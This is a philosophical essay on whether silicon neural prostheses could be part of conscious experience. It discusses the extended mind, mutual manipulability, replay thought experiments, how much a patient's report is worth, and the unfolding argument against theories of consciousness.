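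Errors are another problem, because a device that performs well alone may be far from good enough as one of many. The early model's predictions for rats were right about 90 per cent of the time, which was enough when the rest of the brain was alive and could cope with the mistakes. But if a signal had to pass through ten such devices in a row, with independent errors and nothing in between to correct them, it would arrive intact only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). A real brain isn't a simple chain, and better devices would make fewer mistakes.

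Engineers could eventually solve all these problems, and a brain made entirely of devices might then do everything a living brain does. Biological theorists would still deny that it had experiences. Mogensen's version of their view is compatible with any number of successful replacements of single brain regions in different patients.

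## Whether interacting with a conscious brain makes a device part of the experience

Biological theorists can accept every success of neural prostheses so far because they think a device only helps to cause experiences, while living tissue constitutes them. That answer can seem strained when the device continually changes what the patient experiences and her experiences change what the device does. One might conclude from this interaction that the device is part of the experience.

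A device can interact with a conscious brain without being part of the experience. After an operation, a patient may press a button to get morphine from a pump. Her pain leads her to press the button, and the morphine eases the pain, but the pump isn't part of her pain. Two friends talking on the telephone affect each other faster and in more detail, since each sentence changes what the other person hears, thinks and feels, yet neither friend is part of the other's experience.

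The pupil of the eye is a less roundabout example than thumbs and telephones. A wider pupil makes the world look brighter, and Laeng and Endestad found in 2012 that pupils also narrow when people look at a pattern that only seems brighter than another. So the pupil and the experience of brightness seem to affect each other without anyone deciding to act. If an optician's drops hold the pupil open, the room looks dazzling and blurred to the patient. The muscle no longer controls how much light enters her eye, but it is hard to believe that part of her experience has disappeared as a result.

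### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have examined this kind of inference most closely in a dispute about thinking and belief. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to make them fit. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head and about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They ask why, if the implant's work is part of her thinking, the computer's work is not.

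Clark and Chalmers's parity principle holds that if part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't currently recalling.

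In "The Extended Mind," Clark and Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind by comparing it with ordinary memory. They argue that a computer that rotates Tetris pieces can be part of the player's thinking by comparing it with a neural implant that does the same job. They take it as clear that the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking, but someone who argues from prostheses to a silicon mind needs a reason to accept that.

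In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that something is part of the thinking because it interacts closely with a thinker. They joke that, on his view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Aizawa (2010), in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, repeats two of their earlier examples. In a thermostat, a metal strip expands as the room warms, and this controls the heater that warms the room. The strip and the heater affect each other, but only the strip expands. Similarly, the kidneys filter blood that the heart pumps to them, but the heart doesn't filter anything.

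Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept the parity principle, which they take to mean that being in the head isn't what makes a process cognitive. They point out that some spiders begin to digest their prey outside their bodies. In their view, a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and it must involve "non-derived content", or meaning that doesn't depend on a convention. The words in Otto's notebook lack such content, because they mean what they do only because people use them that way.

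However, the right inner nature doesn't seem to be enough either, even with coupling. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, notes that Otto could rely on his partner's memory instead of a notebook, and that the partner's brain states do have non-derived content. She concludes that a mind could extend into another person. But the two friends on the telephone still have separate streams of experience, even though both their brains can support experience and are closely coupled. So if a chip is part of a patient's experience, this must be partly because of how it is connected to her brain, not only because of what it is made of or how much it interacts with her.

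### Replies to the charge of fallacy

Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, blames much of the dispute on miscommunication. He finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil or a neuron is itself cognitive, and prefers to ask when an object becomes a proper part of a larger thinking system. Aizawa responds by asking whether it is unintelligible to say that the left half of the brain is cognitive.

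In the essay collection *The Extended Mind*, Menary (2010) compares remembering with a notebook to a simple neural network, in which a layer of input units sends signals to a hidden layer. Sending these signals makes the input units part of the network, though not part of the hidden layer. He thinks that using a notebook is likewise part of the process of remembering, together with the activity of the brain and body.

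A cochlear implant and a brain can reasonably be said to make up a system that understands speech. But the patient's experience of hearing might consist in the activity of the whole system or of only part of it, just as a neural network as a whole can have a property because of what its hidden layer does. Clark's reply does help in one respect, because a chip wouldn't have to feel anything itself to be part of an experience, since presumably a single neuron doesn't either.

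According to Menary, other contributors attack the distinction between causing and constituting. Susan Hurley complains that philosophers use it without properly explaining it. Don Ross and James Ladyman argue that mature sciences such as physics and economics have no use for it, so cognitive science need not respect it. If they are right, there may be no good answer to whether a particular chip constitutes a patient's experience or only causes it. But if surgeons replaced her whole brain, we would still want to know whether anyone was left who felt anything.

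A more direct reply is that Clark and Chalmers never made the inference. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers says their argument relies on the parity principle, not on coupling. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher agree that the main argument avoids the fallacy, but they think it leaves open an important question about when thinking spreads across a coupled system.

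This defence works for belief if what makes something a belief is the role it plays. Applying it to experience requires assuming that if a piece of tissue was part of an experience, a chip that plays the same role is too. This is true if only the role matters, which functionalists assert and biological theorists deny. So the parity principle can't independently support functionalism about experience.

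### Why Chalmers stops at experience

Clark describes a case that is much closer to a prosthesis than Otto's notebook is. Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage, and an external silicon circuit connected to her brain restores it. According to Chalmers, even Adams, Aizawa and Robert Rupert, among the most persistent opponents of the extended mind, agree that her thinking could extend into the circuit. Chalmers therefore wants to reserve the name "extended mind" for more controversial cases, in which a person uses an object by perceiving it and acting on it.

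But their agreement about Diva concerns cognition, not experience. Adams and Aizawa assume that felt experience isn't essential to cognition, so they can say the circuit does some of Diva's arithmetic without saying it is part of what doing arithmetic feels like. A biological theorist can say this too.

Clark and Chalmers allowed in 1998 that experiences might depend only on what is inside the person. Chalmers later wrote that showing otherwise would require a case in which two people, Olga and Twin Olga, are exactly alike inside but have different experiences because of their surroundings. He couldn't find a convincing case, and he suggested that experience may need faster and richer access to information than things outside us allow. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the joy?*, also concluded that the arguments for extended cognition don't apply to consciousness.

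Vold objects that light carries information to the eye very quickly, and that electronic parts can be faster than neurons. She also points out that the parts of a watch move at different speeds but work together as long as each does its job at the right time. Finally, she says that outside processes change our experience in real time, and asks why they shouldn't also help constitute it. Her objections weaken the appeal to speed, but the last one doesn't help show that experience extends beyond the brain, because a flickering lamp also changes experience in real time.

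Chalmers thinks Vold is right about speed, and now appeals to directness instead. He holds that experience goes with information that is directly available for controlling what a person says and does. Information in Otto's notebook has to travel from the page to his eye, then to his visual cortex, and then to the areas that control his actions. Information already at the right stage of the visual system has to travel only part of the way from the visual cortex to those areas.

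Chalmers's proposal doesn't exclude silicon. He says that consciousness could easily extend outside the head if the neural basis of an experience moved into an external circuit connected directly to the rest of the brain. On his account, a cochlear implant, like a natural ear, is presumably too far from the areas that control action to be part of the experience of hearing, but a chip in the visual cortex might be close enough to be part of seeing. A biological theorist could accept that experience needs this kind of direct connection and say that it also needs living tissue.

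### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposes a test that scientists might use to tell the working components of a mechanism from its other parts and its surroundings. Suppose that X is a part of a system S. According to Craver, X's activity is a component of S's activity if

- some intervention on X's activity would change S's activity; and
- some intervention on S's activity would change X's activity.

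Mutual manipulability means that changing a part changes what the whole system does, and changing what the system does changes the part. Neuroscientists test the first condition by damaging or stimulating the hippocampus and seeing whether an animal's memory changes. They test the second by giving the animal a memory task and seeing whether cells in its hippocampus fire differently.

A cochlear implant meets the first condition, because switching off an electrode changes what the patient hears. The second is harder to check. A louder sound would change the implant's pulses, but the sound reaches the implant before it affects the patient's hearing. An experimenter would have to change the experience without going through the implant, for example by stimulating the auditory cortex or asking the patient to concentrate on one of two voices. An ordinary implant doesn't respond to signals from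 the brain, so its pulses wouldn't change and it would fail the second condition. The patient might turn up the volume because a voice seemed faint, but if that were enough to meet the condition, the morphine pump would meet it too.

A natural ear does better, because some nerve fibres run from the brain to the inner ear and adjust its sensitivity. Engineers could give an implant a similar connection, so that its output changed when the patient concentrated on a voice. The implant would then meet both conditions, but the connection seems unlikely to turn it from a cause of the patient's hearing into part of that hearing.

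Suppose a chip replaces a small area of visual cortex that responds to colour, and exchanges signals with the surrounding areas as the original tissue did. If an engineer alters the chip, a red card may look grey to the patient. If she closes her eyes and imagines a red card, signals from other areas may change what the chip does. The chip seems to pass the test easily, and a functionalist will regard it as part of her experience.

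The biological theorist can reply that we must assume X is part of S before we can apply the test. This assumption is uncontroversial in Craver's examples, since the hippocampus is obviously part of the animal that remembers, but it is the point in dispute for the chip. Even if the experience belonged to the living tissue alone and the chip only exchanged signals with that tissue, both interventions would have the same results as if the chip were part of S.

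### Changing a whole without changing its parts

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) raise a more general objection in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*. To find out whether one thing affects another, an experimenter has to change the first without also changing the second by a separate route. This may be impossible if the first thing is a whole and the second is one of its parts. Nobody can change the shape of a crowd without moving some of the people in it, and their movement isn't an effect of the change in shape. An intervention on a whole is "fat-handed" because it also acts on some of the parts.

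If the patient's experience consists partly in the chip's activity, so do attempts to change that experience. When she imagines a red card, other parts of her brain send signals to the chip. The experimenter can observe the signals arriving and the chip responding, but can't isolate an effect of the experience on the chip. We would expect the same result from the wiring whether or not the chip is part of the experience.

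In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the account to say, roughly, that the components of a mechanism are whatever lies causally between its input and its output. This works well for a capacity such as naming colours. The chip lies between the red card and the word "red", so it is a component of the mechanism by which the patient names the colour, as are the optic nerve and the nerves to her tongue. But to apply the revised test to her experience of red, we would have to know where along this path the experience begins and ends.

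### Prerequisites, substrates and consequences

Researchers who look for the neural basis of consciousness have the same difficulty. In a typical experiment, they show people a picture so faint or brief that it is seen on only some trials, then compare brain activity between the trials where it was seen and those where it was missed. Jaan Aru and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, point out that the difference may include prerequisites of the experience, such as a moment of better attention just before the picture appeared, and consequences, such as storing the picture in memory or getting ready to report it, as well as the activity that the experience consists in, often called its substrate.

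Most existing devices seem to deal with the prerequisites or consequences of experience. A cochlear implant supplies signals that hearing depends on, while a speech interface picks up the brain activity that follows a decision about what to say. The hippocampal stimulator may do both, since it affects how the brain stores a picture the patient has already seen, which helps her recognise it later.

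A chip in the visual cortex could belong in any of these categories. Experimenters can reduce the consequences by not asking for a report, and they can sometimes identify a prerequisite because it ends before the experience starts. But some prerequisites last as long as the experience does. Blood has to keep delivering oxygen to the cortex, and certain cells in the brainstem have to keep the rest of the brain awake. If the chip were a lasting prerequisite, switching it off would immediately end the patient's experience of colour and switching it on again would bring the experience back, just as if the chip were part of the substrate.

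### A brain with a piece missing

Imagining a chip's signals without the chip is useful because the two normally come together. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah supposes that surgeons remove part of a brain and put nothing in its place. At the cut edge, the remaining tissue happens to receive exactly the signals that the missing part would have sent, so it keeps working as it would have in an intact brain. The surgeons then remove more and more of the brain.

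Mallah, a functionalist, thinks that the person's consciousness would have to diminish, and that this would happen gradually, without her being able to notice. If her visual system were gone but the areas responsible for her beliefs about her own experience were intact, she would wrongly believe that she could see.

He illustrates this with somebody adding 23 and 45. The intact brain works out that the answer is 68 and that there is nothing to carry. A partial brain that handles only the tens works out that 2_ plus 4_ is 6_ and that there is nothing to carry. It is unaware that anything is missing, but nothing in it represents that 3 plus 5 is 8.

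The example is also useful for comparing devices. The part that adds the tens needs to know only whether to carry one, so different things could stand in for the part that adds the units:

| What supplies the signal | Result for 23 + 45 | Result for 27 + 45 |
|---|---|---|
| The original tissue | No carry, so 6_ | Carry, so 7_ |
| A circuit that adds the units | No carry, so 6_ | Carry, so 7_ |
| A wire stuck at "no carry" | No carry, so 6_ | No carry, so 6_ (wrong) |

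While the person adds 23 and 45, the remaining tissue receives the same signal in all three cases. The stuck wire would give the right signal for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, but it doesn't do any adding, so a functionalist will say that the person with the wire lacks whatever the missing tissue contributed to her experience. A functionalist can say that the circuit restores this contribution, provided the circuit works enough like the tissue. A circuit that looked up "carry" or "no carry" in a table may not, since it would always send the right signal without working out that 3 and 5 make 8. A similar doubt applies to Berger's equations for the hippocampus, which were designed to give the right output by different means.

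A biological theorist will say that both devices leave the patient with a partial brain, however well the circuit adds. The two sides disagree about the circuit, but neither can infer from a correct signal that its source is part of the experience. In Mallah's original case, the correct signals arrive by an enormous coincidence, and there is no device that could be part of the experience.

### What the partial brain means for Joe

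Mallah's case is a problem for the fading qualia argument, which relies on the claim that an attentive, rational person couldn't be badly wrong about her own experience. He says the partial brain is an exception, and admits opponents of functionalism can use it to argue that only the living part of a half-silicon brain has any experience, and that the experience becomes more partial as surgeons replace more tissue. Joe would then have some vivid experiences and lack others, instead of having faint ones.

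In a related argument, Mark Bishop imagines replacing a system's parts with dummies that run through a fixed series of states. According to Mallah, Chalmers replies that the dummies would gradually destroy the system's beliefs as well as its experience, so the system would not be left falsely believing that it has vivid experiences. Mallah thinks this reply fails when the areas that support those beliefs are still intact.

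He seems right that the partial brain shows how such a mistake could occur. But its mistake has an obvious explanation, because the signals its missing visual system would have sent now arrive by fluke and no longer depend on anything that sees. Joe's chips, by contrast, respond to the red uniforms as reliably as his neurons did. A functionalist can therefore accept that the partial brain is wrong about its experience and still find it very strange that Joe would be wrong about his.

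### Replaying a brain

Mallah takes tissue away and keeps the signals it would have sent. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine keeping all the tissue and its activity while the neurons stop controlling one another. Their thought experiment starts with recording every spike of every neuron in a woman's brain while she looks at a green light and presses a button to report seeing it. This is far beyond present technology, since the largest electrode array they mention has 65,536 channels and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

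Then they change her brain in stages:

1. They replay the recording into all her neurons. An electrode in each one forces its voltage to follow the recording and overrides any influence from other neurons. She presses the button again because the neurons that control her hand fire as before.
2. They block all the synapses in her brain with light, so that no neuron can affect another. The replay continues, and every neuron fires exactly as it did.
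3. They cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and move it away from the rest of the brain, while replaying the recording into both. They could go on dividing the brain until its neurons were scattered individually.

The first stage has a small-scale precedent. Experimenters have replayed a recorded spike into one side of a large squid synapse, and the cell on the other side responded almost exactly as it had to the original.

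Gidon and colleagues ask at each stage whether the woman still experiences green. If she doesn't at the first stage, the same firing in the same neurons can occur with or without the experience, so firing alone can't produce it. If she does, it is hard to see why blocking the synapses should matter, because the synapses no longer affect when any neuron fires. And if blocking them makes no difference, one has to explain why cutting the neurons apart would. Anyone who answers yes at every stage has to accept that a collection of scattered neurons can experience green.

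Pylyshyn's chips changed the material but kept the causal relations between the parts, whereas the replay removes those relations and, at least for the first two stages, keeps the material. According to integrated information theory, the woman loses consciousness as soon as the replay starts. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field could say that she stays conscious until the surgeons move her visual cortex. Gidon and colleagues think several other theories, including functionalist ones, give no clear reason why she should ever lose consciousness.

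That seems wrong about functionalism as Chalmers defines it. Functional organization includes the rules by which the parts affect one another. During the replay each neuron follows the recording instead, so the organization is gone even though the sequence of states is the same. Chalmers's principle is only that the same organization is enough for the same experience, so it doesn't strictly imply that the experience is gone too. But a functionalist who thinks the woman saw green because of her brain's organization has no reason to expect her to see green during the replay.

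This implies that electrodes could remove an experience while idle, which is hard to believe. Suppose that the researchers replay the recording while showing her the same green light, with her brain in the same starting state. If we ignore random noise, each neuron's normal inputs will bring it to the recorded voltage anyway, so the electrodes have nothing to correct. The neurons make one another fire, and the electrodes only ensure that they would have fired the same way if their inputs had been different. A functionalist could deny that the idle electrodes remove her experience by counting only the influences that actually operate, but would then need a new definition of functional organization. Chalmers concedes, in a comment that Mallah quotes, that it may be hard to see how unused possibilities could matter to consciousness, but adds that it is hard to see how any physical property could.

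### Which side of the electrode

A biological theorist can more easily say that the woman sees green during the first stage. Gidon and colleagues think Searle could say so if, for example, the power to produce experience lay in how spikes travel along living nerve fibres. On that view, a prosthesis could control every neuron in her brain without being part of her experience, because it would only cause the activity in living tissue that makes up the experience.

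The two views also differ about implants that stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. Engineers would like to use more electrodes over a larger area to produce a sharper image. But Gidon and colleagues suggest that if experience depends on neurons affecting one another, stimulation beyond some limit may reduce it, because the electrodes would prevent too many neurons from interacting. Today's implants are probably far below this limit, since they excite a small part of the cortex and don't override all the other input its neurons receive.

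Suppose engineers replace the recording with a computer that calculates what each of the woman's neurons should do next, given what the others have just done, and makes them do it. The neurons depend on one another again, but only through the computer. If the computer's internal organization is similar enough to the brain's, a functionalist should say the computer is now part of what makes up her experience. Her neurons may do little more than carry its output to her muscles.

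A biological theorist would look at the same arrangement and see a living brain, full of its usual activity, attached to an elaborate stimulator. They would say that any experience was in the neurons. The functionalist and the biological theorist could agree about every signal that passed through the electrodes, and about what would happen if any signal changed, and still disagree about which side of the electrodes the experience was on. (Lerchner's transduction fallacy would not settle this for them, since it concerns a program connected to the world and not a computer connected to a conscious brain.)

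### Chips and living tissue

If a change in a chip reliably changes what a patient says she sees, and other explanations such as a general disturbance have been ruled out, we have good evidence that the chip affects either her experience or her report of it. If the brain also affects the chip, the chip is part of a system that responds to what the patient is doing. That may be all an engineer needs to know. A functionalist would expect this interaction if the chip were part of the experience, but a biological theorist would expect it even if the chip were not.

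The evidence that living tissue is part of an experience is much the same. Neuroscientists might say that a patch of visual cortex constitutes the experience of colour because damage to it makes the world look grey, stimulating it produces colours, and its activity changes with the colours people report. All of this could also be true of the chip, which the biological theorist regards as only a cause of the experience. So if these findings aren't enough to show that the chip is part of the experience, they aren't enough to show that the patch it replaced was either.

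To judge whether the patch is part of an experience, it can help to check whether the same kind of experience occurs without it. People see colours in dreams with their eyes shut, which suggests that the retina isn't part of the experience of colour. This isn't conclusive, because a violinist is part of an orchestra's performance even if the orchestra could play the symphony without her. Functionalists have particular reason to be careful with this test, since they think different things can constitute the same kind of experience on different occasions.

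Biological theorists have one advantage, which is that no one has yet found an experience without any living tissue. People with living brains have experiences, so at least some living tissue is either part of what constitutes those experiences or closely connected with it. But this evidence is about whole people, so it doesn't show whether a patient's experience of red consisted in the patch of tissue that the surgeons replaced with a chip, or in other tissue that the patch had only been supplying with signals.

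## Whether the patient's own report could settle it

Suppose surgeons put a chip in the part of a patient's visual cortex that her experience of colour depends on. When she wakes, they hold up a red card, and she says it looks as red as it did the day before. In ordinary medicine this would be good evidence that she still experiences red. Doctors believe patients who say the world has gone grey after a stroke in the same area. But the stroke has changed what that area sends to the rest of the brain, including the parts that produce speech. If a chip sends exactly what the old tissue would have sent, the patient will say the same thing whether or not the chip supports any experience.

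### What an unchanged report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. Here the two hypotheses are that the patient's experience of red survived the operation and that she lost it. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | survived) / P(report | lost).

Suppose a patient whose experience survived would say "no change" 95 per cent of the time, allowing for drowsiness and misunderstood questions. If the chip preserves function, a patient who had lost the experience would also say it 95 per cent of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the report does not alter the odds that the experience survived.

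In other cases, losing the experience would usually change what a person says, as it does after a stroke. If someone who had lost it would say "no change" only 19 per cent of the time, the fraction would be 0.95/0.19 = 5. The table shows how three observers should respond in each case.

| Observer | Confidence before the report that experience survived | After "no change", if the chip preserves function | After "no change", if a loss would usually show |
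|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Functionalist | 95% | 95% | 99% |

If the chip preserves function, asking the patient more questions won't help. The surgeons could ask her to sort shades of red or describe a sunset, but all her answers would depend on the same signals. If there is no fact about whether she is having the experience, as Mogensen thinks possible, she will still say that nothing has changed, so her report can't rule that out either.

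If the engineers weren't sure that the chip preserved function, her report gives them reason to be more confident that it does. A biological theorist can agree with them that the device works.

### When the patient notices a difference

Suppose she says instead that the card looks grey. The chip is then probably faulty, because a chip that sent the right signals would not have made her say this. Both sides expect a faulty chip to cause complaints, so her report doesn't show that silicon can't support the experience of colour.

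If 30 of every 100 chips were faulty and 80 per cent of the faulty ones made patients complain, surgeons would hear 24 complaints per 100 operations whether or not silicon could support colour experience. A complaint would therefore not be evidence for either hypothesis.

Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, give a reason why the numbers might differ. They doubt that a silicon part could lack experience and still do everything the tissue did. They expect that such a part would somehow signal to other brain areas that something was missing, and that the patient would complain or behave oddly. They call this a "substitution failure". If they are right, chips should fail more often when silicon is the wrong material. Suppose 60 in 100 would be faulty in that case, producing 48 complaints instead of 24. One complaint should then make an undecided person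 about 67 per cent confident that silicon is the wrong material.

Schneider and Mandik are more cautious. They think a single failure might be the engineers' fault, that only years of failure would count against silicon, and that even then the evidence would not be definitive. This seems right. But on their view, a patient's complaint is informative only because it indicates that the chip's signals are wrong, and engineers who could record those signals could learn this without asking. Schneider and Mandik also give little reason to think that a lack of experience would change the signals.

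### The functionalist's starting point

Chalmers doesn't need the report to be informative. His arguments about fading and dancing qualia rely on the claim that a rational, attentive person is very unlikely to be so wrong about her own experience. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a patient could lose her experience of red and still sincerely judge that she has it. He can make that estimate before the operation, and it doesn't change when she says afterwards that the card looks as red as ever.

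It is reasonable to rely on a prior probability. Chalmers compares the dancing qualia case to the hypothesis that the world came into existence five minutes ago. We are right to dismiss that hypothesis even though no observation counts against it, since everything would look the same if it were true. But almost everyone agrees that the five-minute hypothesis should be dismissed, whereas biological theorists don't agree that the patient is unlikely to be wrong.

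One reader's comment on Mogensen's paper gives a reason to side with Chalmers. A conscious brain and an exact simulation of it would form the same beliefs about their own experience by the same process. If only the brain is conscious, it is a surprising coincidence that its beliefs are true and the simulation's are false, because the process that formed them does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

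A biological theorist can answer that a process may be reliable without being sensitive to the thing it indicates. Natural gas has no smell, so gas companies add a chemical that has one. People who smell this chemical in their kitchens and believe that gas is leaking are usually right, though their noses respond only to the chemical. If somebody released the chemical alone, people would form the same belief and be wrong. Similarly, beliefs about experience might depend only on the brain's organization and still be reliable, because until now that organization has always come with living neurons.

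This answer makes the close match between our experiences and our beliefs about them somewhat less surprising, but gas companies add the smell on purpose so that people will notice leaks. If the material that makes us conscious has no separate effect on what we believe, the biological theorist needs another explanation for the match.

### Why a sceptic need not trust the patient

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers must be trying to persuade someone who isn't sure that Robot, the all-silicon isomorph, is conscious. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, but this person doesn't take its word for it, or she wouldn't need the argument. Yet Chalmers asks her to find it incredible that a half-silicon patient could be mistaken when he says the same thing.

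Suppose we number the series from Entity 0 (Chalmers) to Entity N (Robot), with one more chip at each step. We ordinarily trust Entity 0's reports of his experiences, but the sceptic does not trust Entity N's. She can hardly trust Entity N−1's completely, since it differs from Robot by a single neuron. She could extend her trust in Chalmers forwards along the series or her distrust of Robot backwards, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason in the set-up to prefer either.

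Some philosophers think that introspection can't be wrong, because a genuinely introspective judgment contains the experience it is about. This doesn't help Chalmers, because if they are right, Robot may only be going through a process that resembles introspection. The sceptic will then wonder whether the half-silicon patient is doing the same.

Schwitzgebel also explains how the mistake could come about. In Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, the explanation takes the form of a deliberately simple model, in which one part of the brain, an introspection module, finds out about experiences by sending queries to other parts:

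1. A person wonders whether she is still thirsty, and the module sends a query to region B, which normally supports the experience of thirst.
2. Region B returns a signal, and the module concludes that she is thirsty.
3. Surgeons suppress region B and connect a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
4. The module sends its query again, receives the same signal as before, and concludes that she still feels thirsty.

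If the chip doesn't support experience, her conclusion is false even though the module is working normally. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection probably isn't this simple. He thinks a more complicated version would have the same weakness, because every process that contributes to the judgment would receive the same signals as if the experience were present.

Chalmers could reply that the half-silicon patient, unlike Robot, is conscious, so there is someone to notice a loss. But if she is conscious because she can still hear and feel pain, that gives her no better information about region B. Schwitzgebel's objection therefore seems to succeed against the claim that the argument should persuade someone who starts out neutral, though it doesn't show that the patient has lost anything.

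Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers's conclusion, but for a different reason. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he imagines a universe with at least a thousand species that cooperate on complex projects and use sophisticated language. If only humans were conscious, we would be suspiciously special, as we would be if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. He thinks we should assume we aren't special like this unless we have evidence otherwise. Like Chalmers's claim about rational people, this is a reason to start with a high probability that other materials can support experience, whatever a patient says after surgery.

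Jesse Prinz had raised a related doubt in *Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience* (2003). He was optimistic that scientists could discover which processes in the human brain accompany experience. But one can describe any such process at several levels, including the computation it carries out, the way the neurons fire and the chemistry inside them. In people, all these levels occur together. To find out which level matters, one would have to build something with only some of them, such as a silicon copy, and find out whether it was conscious. Prinz thought we could not confirm whether it was, so he recommended agnosticism about whether a computer could be conscious.

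Prinz's doubt applies more widely than Schwitzgebel's objection. Schwitzgebel says that a certain audience has no reason to accept the patient's word, while Prinz thinks that nobody, not even a convinced functionalist, could confirm that an artificial system was conscious. Whether we should therefore be agnostic depends on whether arguments about what is probable to begin with can ever justify a belief, and they do justify our belief that the world is more than five minutes old.

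### People who are wrong about their own sight

The hardest real cases for Chalmers's premise are people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. The usual cause is damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, often from strokes. A patient may walk into furniture or describe a doctor's clothes wrongly, and blame these mistakes on poor light or lost glasses.

Chalmers sets such patients aside because, once someone's ability to form beliefs is damaged, "anything goes". Joe, the half-silicon patient, has no such damage.

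The damage may not have to be so general. Some people with Anton syndrome are confused or have poor memories, but others can reason well enough about other subjects. A more useful difference is that their mistakes are easy to detect. Someone who says a blue tie is yellow has lost the ability to tell colours apart, along with whatever experience of colour he had, while Joe can still tell hundreds of shades apart. So Anton syndrome shows that people can be badly wrong about their own sight, but in the known cases they have also lost their visual abilities.

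It is also uncertain whether they are wrong about having visual experience. In 1995, Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak described a patient who was blind from damage to her visual cortex but could still form vivid mental images. They suggested that she mistook these images for sight. If so, she was having visual experiences of a sort, and her mistake was to think they came from her eyes. Chalmers could accept such a case without giving up his premise.

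Block thinks that Joe does have a pathology. In his 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, he calls it "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable", and Schwitzgebel agrees. Chalmers judges whether a process is healthy by its organization, while Block also considers its accuracy.

An example from Schwitzgebel separates these two standards. A woman with excellent eyesight looks at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green, so her eyes receive exactly the light they would from a green tree. She says that the tree is green. An optician would find nothing wrong with her eyes, but she will get the tree's color wrong every time she looks through the device. Whether or not we call that a fault in her vision, her good eyesight gives us no reason to trust what she says about the tree. Similarly, the fact that Joe's processes are working as they always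 did doesn't show that they are accurate now.

Block also says that familiar cases provide "no precedent for such massive unreliability". But everyone in those cases had a brain made of neurons, so we can infer little about Joe from the lack of precedent.

Healthy people also make mistakes that bear on the premise. In a study Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin reported in 1998, an experimenter asked pedestrians for directions. While they were talking, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a different experimenter took over. About half the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing the change. People also disagree about whether they feel their shoes constantly or only when they think about their feet, and some of them may be wrong about their own experience.

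Mistakes like these make it less absurd that someone could miss a large change. But the pedestrians could have noticed the switch if they had been looking for it, and anyone who wonders about his shoes can at least pay attention to his feet. Joe could concentrate on the red uniforms for as long as he liked and never discover that his experience had faded. The ordinary cases are therefore a weaker challenge to the premise than Schwitzgebel's objection, which explains why attention would not help Joe.

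### Using unchanged reports against theories

A patient's report is hard to rely on because her words could stay the same while her experience changed. Some researchers have used this possibility to argue against theories of consciousness. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, aimed mainly at integrated information theory. It relies on the fact that one can replace a network with feedback with one without it and get the same outputs.

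For example, a single unit can keep track of whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses. It turns on at the first pulse, off at the second, and so on. It needs feedback, because its next state depends on its last one. If it receives a pulse, then nothing, then two more pulses, its states are on, on, off, on.

An engineer who needs only four steps can use four units in a row. The first unit receives the first input. Each later unit receives the next input and the state of the unit before it, and does what the original unit would have done at that step. The states of the four units are also on, on, off, on, but no signal travels backwards. Integrated information theory gives a network without feedback a φ of zero, so it implies that an unfolded network has no experience as a whole, even if the original had a great deal.

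Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, explains why this might be a problem for the theory. To test a theory of consciousness, scientists compare two things:

- a prediction, which the theory makes from the system's inner workings;
- an inference, which the scientists make from what the system says and does.

Swapping the original network for the unfolded one changes the theory's prediction from experience to no experience, but the inference stays the same because the outputs do. The prediction therefore conflicts with the inference in at least one of the two cases. In an earlier paper, Johannes Kleiner and Hoel extended this argument to any swap that changes the workings a theory bases its predictions on but leaves the outputs the same. They called this the substitution argument. Hoel thinks that if such a swap is always possible, the theory is false before anyone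 runs an experiment.

A theory could avoid the conflict by basing its predictions only on outputs, but then its predictions could never differ from the inferences, and no experiment could count against it. Hoel calls such theories trivial. An example is the view that anything that acts conscious is conscious.

A biological theory of experience seems to fail Hoel's test. If a silicon isomorph replaces a living brain, the theory's prediction changes but the reports don't. Hoel argues that most functionalists face the same problem. For any function that a program can compute, there is a shortest program that computes it. If a theory says that experience depends on how the brain produces its outputs, it will presumably make a different prediction about the shortest program, which produces the same outputs differently. If the theory makes the same prediction about both, then the brain's actual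 program makes no difference to its predictions, and the theory is trivial. Chalmers's principle is about inner organization, which a shortest program would be unlikely to share with a brain.

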